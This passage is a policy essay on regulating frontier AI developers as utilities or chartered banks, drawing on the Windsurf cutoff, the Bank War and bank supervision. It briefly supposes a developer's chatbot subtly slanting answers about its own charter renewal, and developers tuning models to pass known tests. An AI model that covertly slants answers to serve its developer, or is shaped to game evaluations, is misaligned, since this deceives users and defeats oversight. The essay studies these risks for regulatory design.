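| Models and data | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Equal access to models and commercial datasets; common interfaces; shared training; public datasets |
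| Applications | Thousands of companies | Few rules of their own; rules for the lower layers should keep them competitive |

### What each tool would require

Structural separation is the most drastic of the tools. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so a railway with its own coal mine could not deny wagons to other mines. Narechania and Sitaraman would place the main separation between the cloud and the models and applications that run on it. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its models, while Anthropic, which rents its computing, would keep everything it owns. A second separation, between models and applications, would affect OpenAI much more, since it could sell access to its models or run ChatGPT, but not both. Separation is fairly easy to enforce, because a company either owns the forbidden business or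 does not. Jayapal's charter framework includes the first kind of separation. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares it with the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking.

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company stay in both businesses but requires it to treat outside customers as it treats its own units. A developer would have to sell API access to any customer who met its published terms, at the same price and speed as others in the same position. Regulators find this harder to police because they have to detect slightly slower service or a quiet discount, and the customers harmed may be afraid to complain about a supplier they cannot do without.

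Interoperability rules would require rival systems to work together. American telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when they change provider. Similarly, a common API would let a business move its software from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting much of it. Narechania and Sitaraman also raise a much stronger version, in which competitors would jointly train a shared model while each kept its own data. A developer would then have to share improvements that it now treats as trade secrets.

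Price regulation would require a developer to get its charges approved, as Consolidated Edison must. Entry licensing would go further and bar a new company from offering a frontier model until a regulator agreed that the public needed another supplier. Utility commissions used such rules to prevent what they considered wasteful duplication. Narechania and Sitaraman do not recommend entry licensing for developers, and it would fit badly with their aim of increasing competition. They do mention licensing the users of powerful models.

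Public provision places no obligations on private developers, but it makes them compete with a provider that has no shareholders. The government could run a cloud for researchers and start-ups, as Japan was planning to do in 2023 with a supercomputer for AI companies. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal 2024) combines public provision with utility-style regulation under the name "public AI". *After the AI Crash* proposes converting data centres left idle by a crash into a public cloud. The data centres would be cheaper to buy then. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a "public" programme that only rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft would strengthen the companies it was meant to discipline.

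### Windsurf and net neutrality for AI

Nondiscrimination is the tool closest to a usable bill. Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, model their proposal on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company may not favour some internet traffic over the rest.

Their main evidence is Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a start-up whose AI tool wrote and reviewed software code. By April 2025 Windsurf had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to several Claude models, and some frustrated users left for competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritizing lasting partnerships, and co-founder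 Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic supplied Windsurf but also competed with it through its own coding tool, Claude Code.

The sample bill would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. A developer could sell faster service at a higher price if it offered the same terms to all similarly situated customers. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, give companies it had invested in priority access to scarce computing power, or use confidential information from a customer's application to build a competing one. It would also have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing service.

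Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off. That depends on whether Windsurf was "similarly situated" to Anthropic's other customers, and a court might decide either way. Unlike an ordinary customer, Windsurf was about to be owned by OpenAI, which could have used the account to study Claude or even to train on its answers. The lasting damage is also uncertain. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and the default was based on Claude. The case is good evidence that a supplier can disrupt a successful customer within a week, but weaker evidence that it can destroy one.

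*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for a similar ban on unjust discrimination. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. The sample bill does not specify who would enforce the ban. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency, arguing that Congress never regulated the data, cloud and search markets on which AI depends and now relies on laws written for other industries.

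### Training data as infrastructure

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks this approach starts in the wrong place. Cohen's *Public Utility for What?* (2026) treats the huge datasets behind AI models as infrastructure in their own right. Much of the data comes from online platforms that track people and reward content that keeps their attention. Cohen thinks this is partly why AI models present invented information as fact and sometimes produce antisocial content.

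Fair access to a model does not correct either fault. Cohen argues that utility law concentrates on who can use a service and on what terms, and mostly leaves the company to choose its inputs and design its system. A commission can ensure that every household gets electricity at a fair price even if the power station burns the dirtiest coal available. Cohen would require developers to disclose how they assemble their data and would restrict the use of some kinds of data, including paid promotional content and records of how people engage with platforms.

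The comparison with fuel is limited because developers change a model's behaviour considerably after its first round of training, so poor data does not determine the result as coal determines a power station's emissions. However, Cohen's point about the scope of utility law does not depend on the comparison, and it is very important for safety.

### A young industry with a changing product

Many investors and economists would say the market is too young to need such rules. At the end of 2023 OpenAI received half of all business spending on model APIs. By 2025 its share had fallen to 27 per cent, while Anthropic had 40 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but they fit the general pattern of a changing market leader. A regulator who had designed rules around OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have had to redesign them by 2025.

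Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still do serious harm, because in a fast-moving field a small head start grows quickly and can become lasting control of the market. They add that a developer whose models learned to improve themselves might never lose its lead. The argument about head starts is weaker when several similar models are on sale, as they are now. The possibility of self-improving models is a more serious concern, though still a prediction.

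Narechania and Sitaraman argue instead that the industry's products change quickly but its structure does not. Antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time, so rules made in advance may be the only way to act before the leaders are entrenched. They also doubt that open models will solve the problem, because those models need the same chips and clouds. They expected that these models might quickly fall behind. So far the best ones are only months behind, but they still need the same chips and clouds, which supports early rules for the cloud more than for models.

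Price control is another difficulty. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, while two models can answer the same question very differently in quality. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, but one model may use ten times as many tokens as another to solve the same problem. A commission would also have to decide whether customers should pay for failed training runs, and the developer might replace the model before the hearings ended.

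The neutrality proposal sets no prices, as its supporters can point out, but equal treatment may not be enough without some control over them. Suppose a developer charges every coding tool, including its own, $100 a month for access. An outside company loses that $100, while the developer only moves it from one part of its business to another, so it can sell its own tool for $90 until its rivals leave the market. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine the developer's prices, or Congress would have to separate the two businesses. Cloud computing is easier to regulate in this respect because an hour on a given chip is much closer to a standard product.

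### Harm to people who are not customers

Utility law governs the relationship between a company and its current and prospective customers, but the gravest fears about AI concern harm to third parties. For example, someone could use a model to start an epidemic that kills people who have never used the model, and fair pricing would not protect them. An AGI developer could obey every utility rule while selling a dangerous capability to anyone on equal terms.

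Wider access to AI could increase the risk to outsiders. A monopolist usually charges more and sells less than a competitive industry would. This hurts customers, but if each sale carries a small risk to outsiders, it also reduces the total risk. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The article argues for several duties, including reasonable rates and access, but those two would not reduce that danger.

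Narechania and Sitaraman limit their argument to market concentration, though they suggest that competition could also reduce some harms from AI applications, such as inaccurate diagnoses or poor privacy. Competition probably could reduce harms that buyers notice and care about, as hospitals care about accuracy. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. A customer who wants help with a crime will prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, and easier switching would also help that customer move to it.

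A duty to serve could interfere with safety precautions. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model skilled at hacking only to security firms it has vetted. A rejected firm could call this discrimination, and the developer would have to show that the refusal was reasonable. Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow refusals on security grounds, but they wrote in their sample bill that nothing in the section requires a developer to "protect against" malicious activity. That wording excuses developers from taking precautions, when the aim was surely to permit them. The ban on *unreasonable* discrimination would probably protect a careful developer anyway, but Congress would still do better to permit such refusals explicitly and specify who decides whether a safety reason is genuine.

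American power stations are subject to both utility law and separate environmental rules. As Cohen points out, the limits on what they may discharge come from the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. An AGI developer regulated as a utility would likewise need separate rules on matters such as testing, security and dangerous uses, and Congress could impose those rules without making the developer a utility.

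Utility regulation could still make such rules easier to apply. Narechania and Sitaraman note that officials can act at the concentrated layers because nearly every user must pass through them. The law could hold cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, so that the companies would screen customers, or it could require users of powerful models to hold a licence. Both measures would protect outsiders directly, but Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that the measures would also make it harder for small companies to enter the market. Breaking up the cloud giants would leave officials with more companies to watch.

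## The First and Second Banks of the United States: when a charter expires

Utility rules normally stay in force until repealed, but a charter can have an end date, as Jayapal's ten-year charters would. Congress gave twenty-year charters to two banks that mattered to the whole economy, the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and neither charter was renewed.

### Private banks with public duties

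Both banks took deposits from the public and lent to merchants and farmers. They also held the federal government's money, moved it around the country and paid the government's bills. The Treasury put up 20 per cent of the capital ($2 million of the First Bank's $10 million and $7 million of the Second Bank's $35 million), and private investors put up the rest. Each bank had 25 directors. Shareholders elected all of them at the First Bank, while the President appointed five at the Second.

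State-chartered banks, which competed with the national bank, issued their own paper notes and promised to exchange them for gold or silver. As Hill explains in *The First Bank of the United States*, the national bank accumulated these notes in the course of business. When it wanted to slow lending, it presented them for payment, which left the state banks short of coin and forced them to issue fewer notes.

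The Treasury Secretary could inspect the First Bank's books, demand a statement every week and withdraw the government's deposits at any time. But the bank's existence as a company depended on its charter. If Congress let the charter expire, the bank had to wind up its business or find another legislature to charter it. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The First Bank of the United States*, James Madison, then a congressman, had objected from the start that the 20-year term was too long for an untried institution in so young a country.

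### The First Bank loses by one vote

The First Bank's shareholders asked for renewal in 1808. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, recommended it in 1809, but Congress held no real debate until January 1811, less than two months before the charter ran out. The House then voted 65 to 64 to postpone the bill indefinitely. In February the Senate tied 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against renewal.

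Many opponents repeated the argument of 1791 that the Constitution gave Congress no power to create a bank. Others objected that foreigners, mostly British, owned about 70 per cent of the shares at a time when war with Britain looked likely. This objection was weaker than it sounded, because foreign shareholders could not vote and closing the bank meant sending roughly $7 million abroad to repay them. State banks, which had grown in number from a handful in 1791 to around a hundred, opposed the bank because they stood to gain the government's deposits. The Federalists, who had founded the bank, were also out of power.

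Little of this concerned the bank's performance. Madison, by then President, favoured renewal because the bank had worked so well, according to the ABA Banking Journal, though he did little to press Congress. The country went to war in 1812 without its main lender. State banks issued notes faster than they acquired coin, and in 1814 many stopped redeeming their notes. Madison signed the Second Bank's charter in 1816.

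### The Bank War

President Andrew Jackson first attacked the Second Bank in December 1829, when its charter had more than six years to run. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, tried to negotiate and to win over the public. Wells (2023), in *The Bank War*, reports that Jackson eventually asked for ten reforms and that the renewal bill contained seven. Morrison (2015), in *This means (bank) war!*, argues that the two men came close to a settlement, but Jackson came to believe that no reform could curb the bank's growing power.

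The bank's charter ran until March 1836, so if Jackson won the election of 1832, he would hold the veto until it expired. Biddle reasoned that Jackson would be readier to use it once he no longer needed votes. Henry Clay, who had spoken against renewal in 1811 but was now running against Jackson as the bank's champion, wanted the issue for his campaign. Biddle applied for renewal in January 1832, four years early. The Senate passed the bill by 28 to 20 and the House by 107 to 85, but Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. The bank's supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

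In his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, Jackson called the bank's exclusive privileges a gift of many millions to its shareholders. The 1816 charter barred Congress from creating any rival national bank outside the District of Columbia, and the recharter bill would have extended that restriction by fifteen years. Jackson argued that one Congress had no right to bind later ones in this way. He also objected to the bank's foreign shareholders and its exemption from state taxes, and denied that the Supreme Court's approval of the bank in 1819 obliged him to sign. He warned that the bank's leaders could use its money to influence elections.

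Biddle had given him grounds for that warning. Campbell estimates in *Bankrolling the Republic* that the bank spent between $50,000 and $100,000 on agents and printed propaganda from the start of Jackson's presidency to the veto. Over the same period it lent roughly $100,000 to newspaper editors and between $150,000 and $200,000 to congressmen. One agent lent small sums to Pennsylvania legislators without expecting repayment, then begged Biddle to burn the letter describing the loans. Biddle also arranged a $15,000 loan to James Watson Webb, a New York editor, without recording it in the bank's books or taking it to the board.

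The loans to congressmen are less damning. A Senate report put them at about $237,000 in 1826, before Jackson's election, and at almost the same in 1834. Campbell concludes that most of the lending to politicians and editors was ordinary business, and treats the secret loans and direct spending as the real abuse. On Jackson's side, a congressional inquiry described in We're History's *A Vast Political Corporation* found that postmasters and friendly editors had misused Post Office funds to advance the party.

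Jackson won the election easily and did not wait for the charter to expire before acting against the bank. The charter let the Treasury Secretary move the government's deposits elsewhere. When one Secretary refused, Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order in the autumn of 1833. Federal deposits at the bank fell from $7.5 million in November to about $2 million the following March. The money went to selected state banks, soon known as "pet banks". Taney owned shares in one of them, and a Jackson adviser wanted the deposits "in hands politically friendly".

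Biddle responded by calling in loans and making fewer new ones. Some of this was unavoidable because the bank had just lost a large part of its deposits. But he also hoped that a credit shortage would turn the public against Jackson. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* describes how the plan backfired. Businesses that needed credit blamed Biddle, and the episode seemed to prove Jackson's point about the bank's power. Congress received more than 700 petitions about the deposits, and about 70 per cent asked for the money to be returned to the bank, but in April 1834 the House voted against a new charter. The bank resumed normal lending that summer, and its federal charter lapsed in March 1836.

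### A good bank that lost an election

Historians broadly agree that the Second Bank was managed disastrously for two years and very capably afterwards, as Green reports in *Economic perspective on the political history of the Second Bank*. Its first president, William Jones, was a politician who had already gone bankrupt. Madison and his Treasury Secretary wanted him in the post. They appointed five of the bank's directors and apparently also lobbied over the election of the shareholders' directors. Some directors lent themselves money without security, and the bank nearly failed. It then cut credit so sharply that it deepened the depression that followed the Panic of 1819. This was the clearest failure in either bank's history, and it happened when the White House had the most say in choosing the management.

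Most scholars credit the Second Bank with fostering stability and growth under Biddle, who took over in 1823, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street*. It kept coin worth about a third of its liabilities, while many state banks kept a tenth or less, as Campbell notes in *The Second Bank of the United States*. Green finds general agreement that it did not prey on state banks, though its discipline cut their profits. Part of the opposition to the bank therefore arose because it was doing its job of restraining state banks.

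Jackson was right, however, that hardly anyone could hold Biddle to account. Biddle controlled more than 30 per cent of the votes in elections for directors and sat on all but one of the bank's committees. In 1833 and 1834 he used the bank to disrupt credit, which it was meant to steady. The threat to the bank's survival caused this mission drift.

The harm from ending the bank's federal charter is harder to judge. A banking panic in 1837 began a long depression. *Jacksonian Monetary Policy, Specie Flows, and the Panic of 1837* (Rousseau, 2000) puts much of the blame for the panic on transfers of federal money between banks and on a policy that drew coin to the West. *Jackson, the Bank War, and the Legacy of the Second Bank* (Rousseau, 2021) argues that the bank's destruction probably spread banking services more widely in the long run. The bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter. *Nicholas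 Biddle and the Bank War* (Campbell) describes how Biddle, freed from his federal duties, speculated in cotton and took greater risks. The bank closed for good in 1841.

### What an expiry date does

If renewal is worth *V* to a company's owners, and political spending raises the chance of renewal by *p*, the owners can profit by spending up to *p × V*. Jackson put the value of the privileges in the 1832 bill at $17 million, for which the bank would have paid the government $3 million. On those figures renewal was worth $14 million, so raising its probability by one percentage point was worth $140,000, more than Campbell's highest estimate of what the bank spent.

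An expiry date alone does not push a bank into politics. Under the same charter in the 1820s, Biddle mostly stayed out of party politics and judged borrowers by their credit. The bank's campaign began after Jackson, who could block renewal, had attacked it. But the date did make the bank easier to end, because Jackson needed only a veto and the support of a third of either house. Abolishing a bank whose charter had no expiry date would have required a majority in both houses.

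The Bank of England made a more peaceful version of the same bargain. *Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman 2003) counts nine renewals of its charter between 1694 and 1844. Parliament usually reopened the charter when war had depleted the Treasury, and the bank paid with cheap loans in return for protection from competitors. In the paper's statistical model, each percentage-point worsening in the government's budget balance made a new charter about 7 per cent more likely in a given year. Nine renewals are a small sample, but the parliamentary debates support this finding. In 1781 one member complained that the government was selling a privilege worth millions for £150,000.

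Parliament used its leverage to get money, which it needed most at the time, rather than better banking. The British government did something similar with the BBC, whose royal charter usually lasts about ten years. In 2015, shortly before a renewal, it got the broadcaster to take on the cost of free television licences for people over 75.

### A ten-year term for AI developers

Under Jayapal's framework, a developer worth $500 billion might have to close if Congress did not reapprove its charter. By the same formula, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of reapproval would be worth up to $5 billion to that developer. AI companies already spend heavily on politics without the threat of losing a charter. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a group of political funds with more than $100 million.

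Biddle had to pay editors to make his case, whereas a developer's own chatbot answers questions from hundreds of millions of people, and a slight slant in its answers about the renewal could be hard to detect. A developer could also imitate Biddle's contraction by warning hospitals and businesses that their service might end. That threat is weaker while several companies sell similar models, because customers could switch. Those rivals could also lobby against renewal, since they would gain from a refusal, as the state banks did.

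Officials could ask for favours unrelated to safety, such as cheap access for the army or gentler answers about the President. They already have some of this leverage. The export-control order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw a model even though the company had no charter to revoke, much as Taney moved the deposits while the bank's charter was still in force. A charter close to expiry would make every other threat more frightening. A developer whose federal charter lapsed could not continue under a state charter as Biddle's bank did, because the framework would bar it from doing business in the country.

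There is also a good argument for an expiry date. A charter without one protects whatever terms Congress first agreed to, and an AI charter written in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2036. Companies that benefit from old terms will resist changing them, and Congress finds it easy to do nothing unless an expiry date forces a decision. The approaching renewal led Biddle to accept seven of Jackson's ten reforms, more than any other pressure had achieved. Madison's 1791 objection also applies more strongly to a technology that changes within months.

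Congress can make a charter permanent and still keep the power to amend it. It created the Federal Reserve's regional banks in 1913 with twenty-year charters, then removed the limit in 1927. Without that change, the charters would have come up for renewal in 1934, just after the worst banking collapse in American history. Congress has rewritten the Federal Reserve's powers several times since 1927 without having to decide whether the institution should continue to exist.

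Staggering the renewals, so that one or two developers came up each year, would stop a single Congress or President from deciding the whole industry's fate at once. But some developer would always be seeking votes, and officials could make an example of one company. Staggering seems more useful for the terms of board members or regulators than for the companies' right to exist.

Renewal by an agency looks more promising, provided the law limits the grounds for refusal. The Federal Communications Commission must renew a television station's eight-year licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. Under general administrative law, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application, so delay alone cannot close a business. These rules do not keep politics out of renewal.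 In 1973, during the Watergate scandal, associates of President Nixon challenged the licences of two Florida television stations owned by the *Washington Post*'s parent company. The challenges failed, but the company spent heavily on its defence.

The Bank of England's charter offers another model. From the date named in the charter, Parliament could end it by giving a year's notice and repaying what the government owed the bank, but the charter stayed in force until Parliament did so. An AI charter could work similarly, with a public review every ten years, after which Congress could end or change the charter. Lawmakers would still have a regular occasion to demand reforms, but a President who wanted to close a developer would need Congress to vote for it.

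## National banks: chartering and continuous supervision

When Congress resumed chartering banks during the Civil War, it stopped voting on each one. Under the National Bank Acts of 1863 and 1864, any group that met published conditions could get a charter from a new official, the Comptroller of the Currency. These charters also ran for twenty years at first, but they did not lead to another Bank War. From 1882 the Comptroller could extend them, and in the 1920s Congress removed the time limit. Jayapal's framework borrows from this system, but the largest AI companies would have to go to Congress.

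### A tax that converted existing banks

Congress wanted a uniform currency and more buyers for its war bonds, so it required national banks to deposit federal bonds with the Treasury to back the notes they issued. An existing state bank could convert and keep its business if the owners of two-thirds of its shares agreed, but few converted at first.

In 1865 Congress passed a 10 per cent tax on state banknotes, which any bank paid when it put them into circulation. A state bank that lent its own notes at 6 per cent would now lose money. The number of state banks fell from nearly 1,500 in 1863 to about 250 in 1868, while the number of national banks rose from 66 to more than 1,600. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1869.

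The national banking system is the closest American precedent for bringing existing AI companies under federal charters. Congress left state banks legal but taxed their banknotes so heavily that issuing them became unprofitable, and most owners then chose to convert to federal charters. A modern version might tax developers without a charter when they sell access to frontier models.

State banks later recovered because the tax applied only to banknotes. As customers switched to cheques, a bank could fund itself with deposits and keep its state charter, and by 1900 state banks outnumbered national ones again. An AI developer might similarly avoid a tax on model access by keeping its best model in-house and selling the software or drugs the model designed.

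### From application to receivership

The founders of a national bank send the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) a business plan and the personal and financial histories of the proposed directors and managers. The OCC judges whether these people are competent and honest, and it can reject them. An AI regulator could review a developer's plans for training and testing in the same way. Judging the fitness of the developer's managers would be harder, because nobody has a long record of managing systems that could outperform their makers, while a banker may have twenty years of loans to show. A vague test of character would also let an administration keep out executives it disliked.

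The founders must also raise capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 billion in assets, $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion in capital can lose $10 billion and still repay its depositors. Capital has no real counterpart in AI safety. A $10 billion reserve would let a developer compensate some victims and give its owners more to lose from carelessness, but it would not contain a dangerous model or recover a stolen copy.

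The OCC usually attaches conditions to its approval. For its first few years, a new bank generally needs the agency's consent before it departs significantly from its business plan. An AI charter could likewise require a developer to get approval before moving from chatbots to agents that run the developer's own research. Developers change direction so often that the regulator would have to answer quickly or hold up much harmless work.

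Once national banks open, examiners visit the small ones every 12 or 18 months, while the largest have permanent teams of examiners. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech given as acting Comptroller, Hsu (2024) said that it can take more than five years to qualify as a national bank examiner and that the heads of the OCC's large-bank teams averaged 29 years at the agency. A new AI supervisor would have no examiners with that much experience and would have to compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

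Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They tell the bank its rating but do not publish it. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can mean it needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. A similar confidential rating could determine how much notice an AI developer must give before a release. Supervisors could probably rate a developer's security and management fairly soon, but they have no agreed scale for the safety of a model.

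For about a century, the Comptroller had few legal remedies short of closing a bank. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), writes that Comptrollers often tolerated violations because closing a bank would also cut off credit to its borrowers. Congress authorised the removal of bank officials and orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966, and fines in 1978. Examiners now usually start with a notice called a "matter requiring attention" and escalate if the bank does not fix the problem. An AI regulator could copy all of these steps. Without them, it would have few remedies short of shutting a developer down.

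When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally takes over as receiver and often sells the business to another bank over a weekend. A receiver for an AI developer could keep its servers running for customers or switch a model off, but the best researchers might resign, and the most likely buyers would be the developer's rivals. Receivership would also need a different trigger, because it normally begins when a bank is running out of money, and an AI developer could be most dangerous when its profits are highest.

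### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them, so comparing closely supervised banks with the rest is misleading. *The impact of supervision on bank performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks across Federal Reserve districts. Records of supervisors' working time show that the largest banks in each district receive extra attention, even after the researchers control for size, complexity and risk. A bank that is among the largest in the Minneapolis district might be only mid-sized in New York's, so the researchers could match it with a similar bank that received less attention.

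The closely watched banks made less risky loans, and their results were less volatile and worsened less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Hirtle and colleagues found that the banks' shares were also less risky but earned correspondingly lower returns. This is good evidence that more supervision reduces ordinary banking risk, though all three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is a supervisor. *Bank Supervision*, a later review of the field by Hirtle and Kovner, again concludes that intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but finds less agreement on whether it has drawbacks.

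Who examines a bank also matters. By law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, so researchers can compare their judgements of the same bank under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) makes this comparison for 1996 to 2010. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better.

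*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed some of the downgrades at their next examination. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners, probably because tougher examiners made them admit to existing losses rather than causing new ones. Banks that a state had treated leniently were more likely to be in severe distress later.

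Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staffing and funding. They found no evidence that examiners were lenient in the hope of being hired by banks. This suggests that an agency responsible for promoting the AI industry should not also supervise it.

### Choosing a supervisor

Banks could often choose who supervised them because federal and state charters coexisted. Before 2008 they had a third option in the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which chartered savings institutions and was funded by their fees. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the OTS. Washington Mutual, which provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the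 OTS in 2010.

Countrywide's case shows that a bank could leave a supervisor it disliked, and that an agency paid by the companies it oversees has a reason to keep them happy. Countrywide made many of its worst loans before switching supervisors, so the new one did not cause those.

AI developers could get a similar choice through private auditors whom they would pay, such as the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to resist deception. An auditor with deep access might know more than an understaffed agency. But if the developer could choose a replacement each year, a strict auditor would risk losing the work. The government could instead assign the auditors and charge developers a fee.

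### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although federal and state examiners had been watching it for years. It had quadrupled in size in a few years by taking deposits from start-ups and technology companies. Of its deposits, 94 per cent were uninsured, against an industry average of about 45 per cent, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022.

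The rules for a bank of its size let it leave most of those losses out of its capital. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion in equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

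The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had not understood how serious the bank's problems were, and they were slow to force changes even when they saw them. When the bank's models showed trouble, managers changed the assumptions, and supervisors did not respond firmly. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. The review partly blamed a shift in policy towards lighter supervision, which made staff gather more evidence before acting.

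Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor from 2009 to 2017, warns against judging supervision only by such cases, since outsiders rarely hear about the failures that examiners prevented. This case is still worrying for AI, because supervisors of an AI developer would be looking for dangers that are much harder to measure. The examiners had the bank's records and decades of institutional experience, and anyone could have calculated the problem from published figures, yet the examiners still acted too late.

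### Examiners inside AI companies

The fullest proposal for supervising AI developers like banks comes from Peter Wills, a legal researcher. He summarises it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they would mostly learn, and pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

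*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that governments should use supervision only when no other form of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets both conditions because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and the worst risks are still uncertain.

In a 2026 essay, Bennett builds on this work and argues that the important feature is sustained attention to each company, whether or not the inspectors work on site. A dedicated team would start with the developer's own process for managing risk and investigate further when something looked wrong, perhaps by repeating a surprising safety test. It could notice dangers from a model used only inside the company, which a check before public release would miss. Few people would be needed. In 2014 the Federal Reserve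 had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank groups, and fewer than eight AI companies are working at the frontier.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a fictional account of a year at a supervised developer. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently at the company. Because they know its habits, they notice when an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two. Separate specialists from a national laboratory test each new model before the company uses it internally. They find that one model is better at hacking than the company thought, and the company has to suspend internal use and add safeguards. The story assumes capable examiners and a cooperative company, so it illustrates the design but is not evidence that it would work.

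Supervision increases the risk of capture, because examiners have wide discretion, work mostly in secret and see the same people every week. Wills proposes rotating examiners between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they had supervised. Other safeguards include examining one issue across all developers at once, giving overlapping duties to several agencies and having outsiders review the examiners' work.

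The waiting period looks like the weakest of these. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that regulators were lenient because they hoped for bank jobs, and Tarullo also doubts that this is a major cause. A waiting period could do harm in AI, because few talented engineers would join an agency if that kept them out of their industry for years afterwards. Comparing companies seems more useful, since an examiner who had become too comfortable with one developer's practices would have to explain why other developers did more.

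### What supervision adds to rules

Regulators cannot measure a bank's risk of failure directly, as they can measure smoke from a power station, so bank rules use substitutes such as capital. Banks learn to satisfy the substitute while taking more risk. For example, an early international rule required capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year, so many banks made promises that lasted just under a year. In Tarullo's account, the distinctive job of supervision is to find practices like this, which comply with the rules but defeat their purpose. Examiners should not use their discretion to impose a stricter standard than the rules intended.

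AI developers could game the rules in the same way, by keeping a training run just under a compute threshold or tuning a model to pass a known test. Examiners inside the company would be more likely to notice. But bank examiners enforce capital rules that reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept in return for more lending. Congress has made no such decision about AI, so the first AI examiners would have to make it themselves, one company at a time, much as bank examiners did in the 1960s. Wills sees this flexibility as an advantage while knowledge is poor, but it would also make it hard to tell whether the examiners had done their job.

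Tarullo doubts that supervision can reliably do even its narrower job in banking, partly because of political pressure. When federal agencies proposed guidance in 2006 to restrain risky commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans. AI supervisors could expect similar complaints if they delayed a model that businesses wanted.

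The other reason is how the agencies manage their examiners. Senior officials cannot watch every examiner, so they issue lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe from criticism, while one who pursues an unlisted danger may be overruled by a superior and lose standing with the bank. Strict leaders can therefore end up with examiners who overlook new risks and pester banks about minor ones. This would be a serious weakness in AI regulation, where the most important danger may well be unlisted.

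Tarullo suggests that the banking agencies try an AI system that flags unusual patterns, and require examiners to record how they responded to each warning. An agency that supervises AI developers would probably want such a tool too, but might have to buy it from a company it supervises.

### The 2026 limits on examiners

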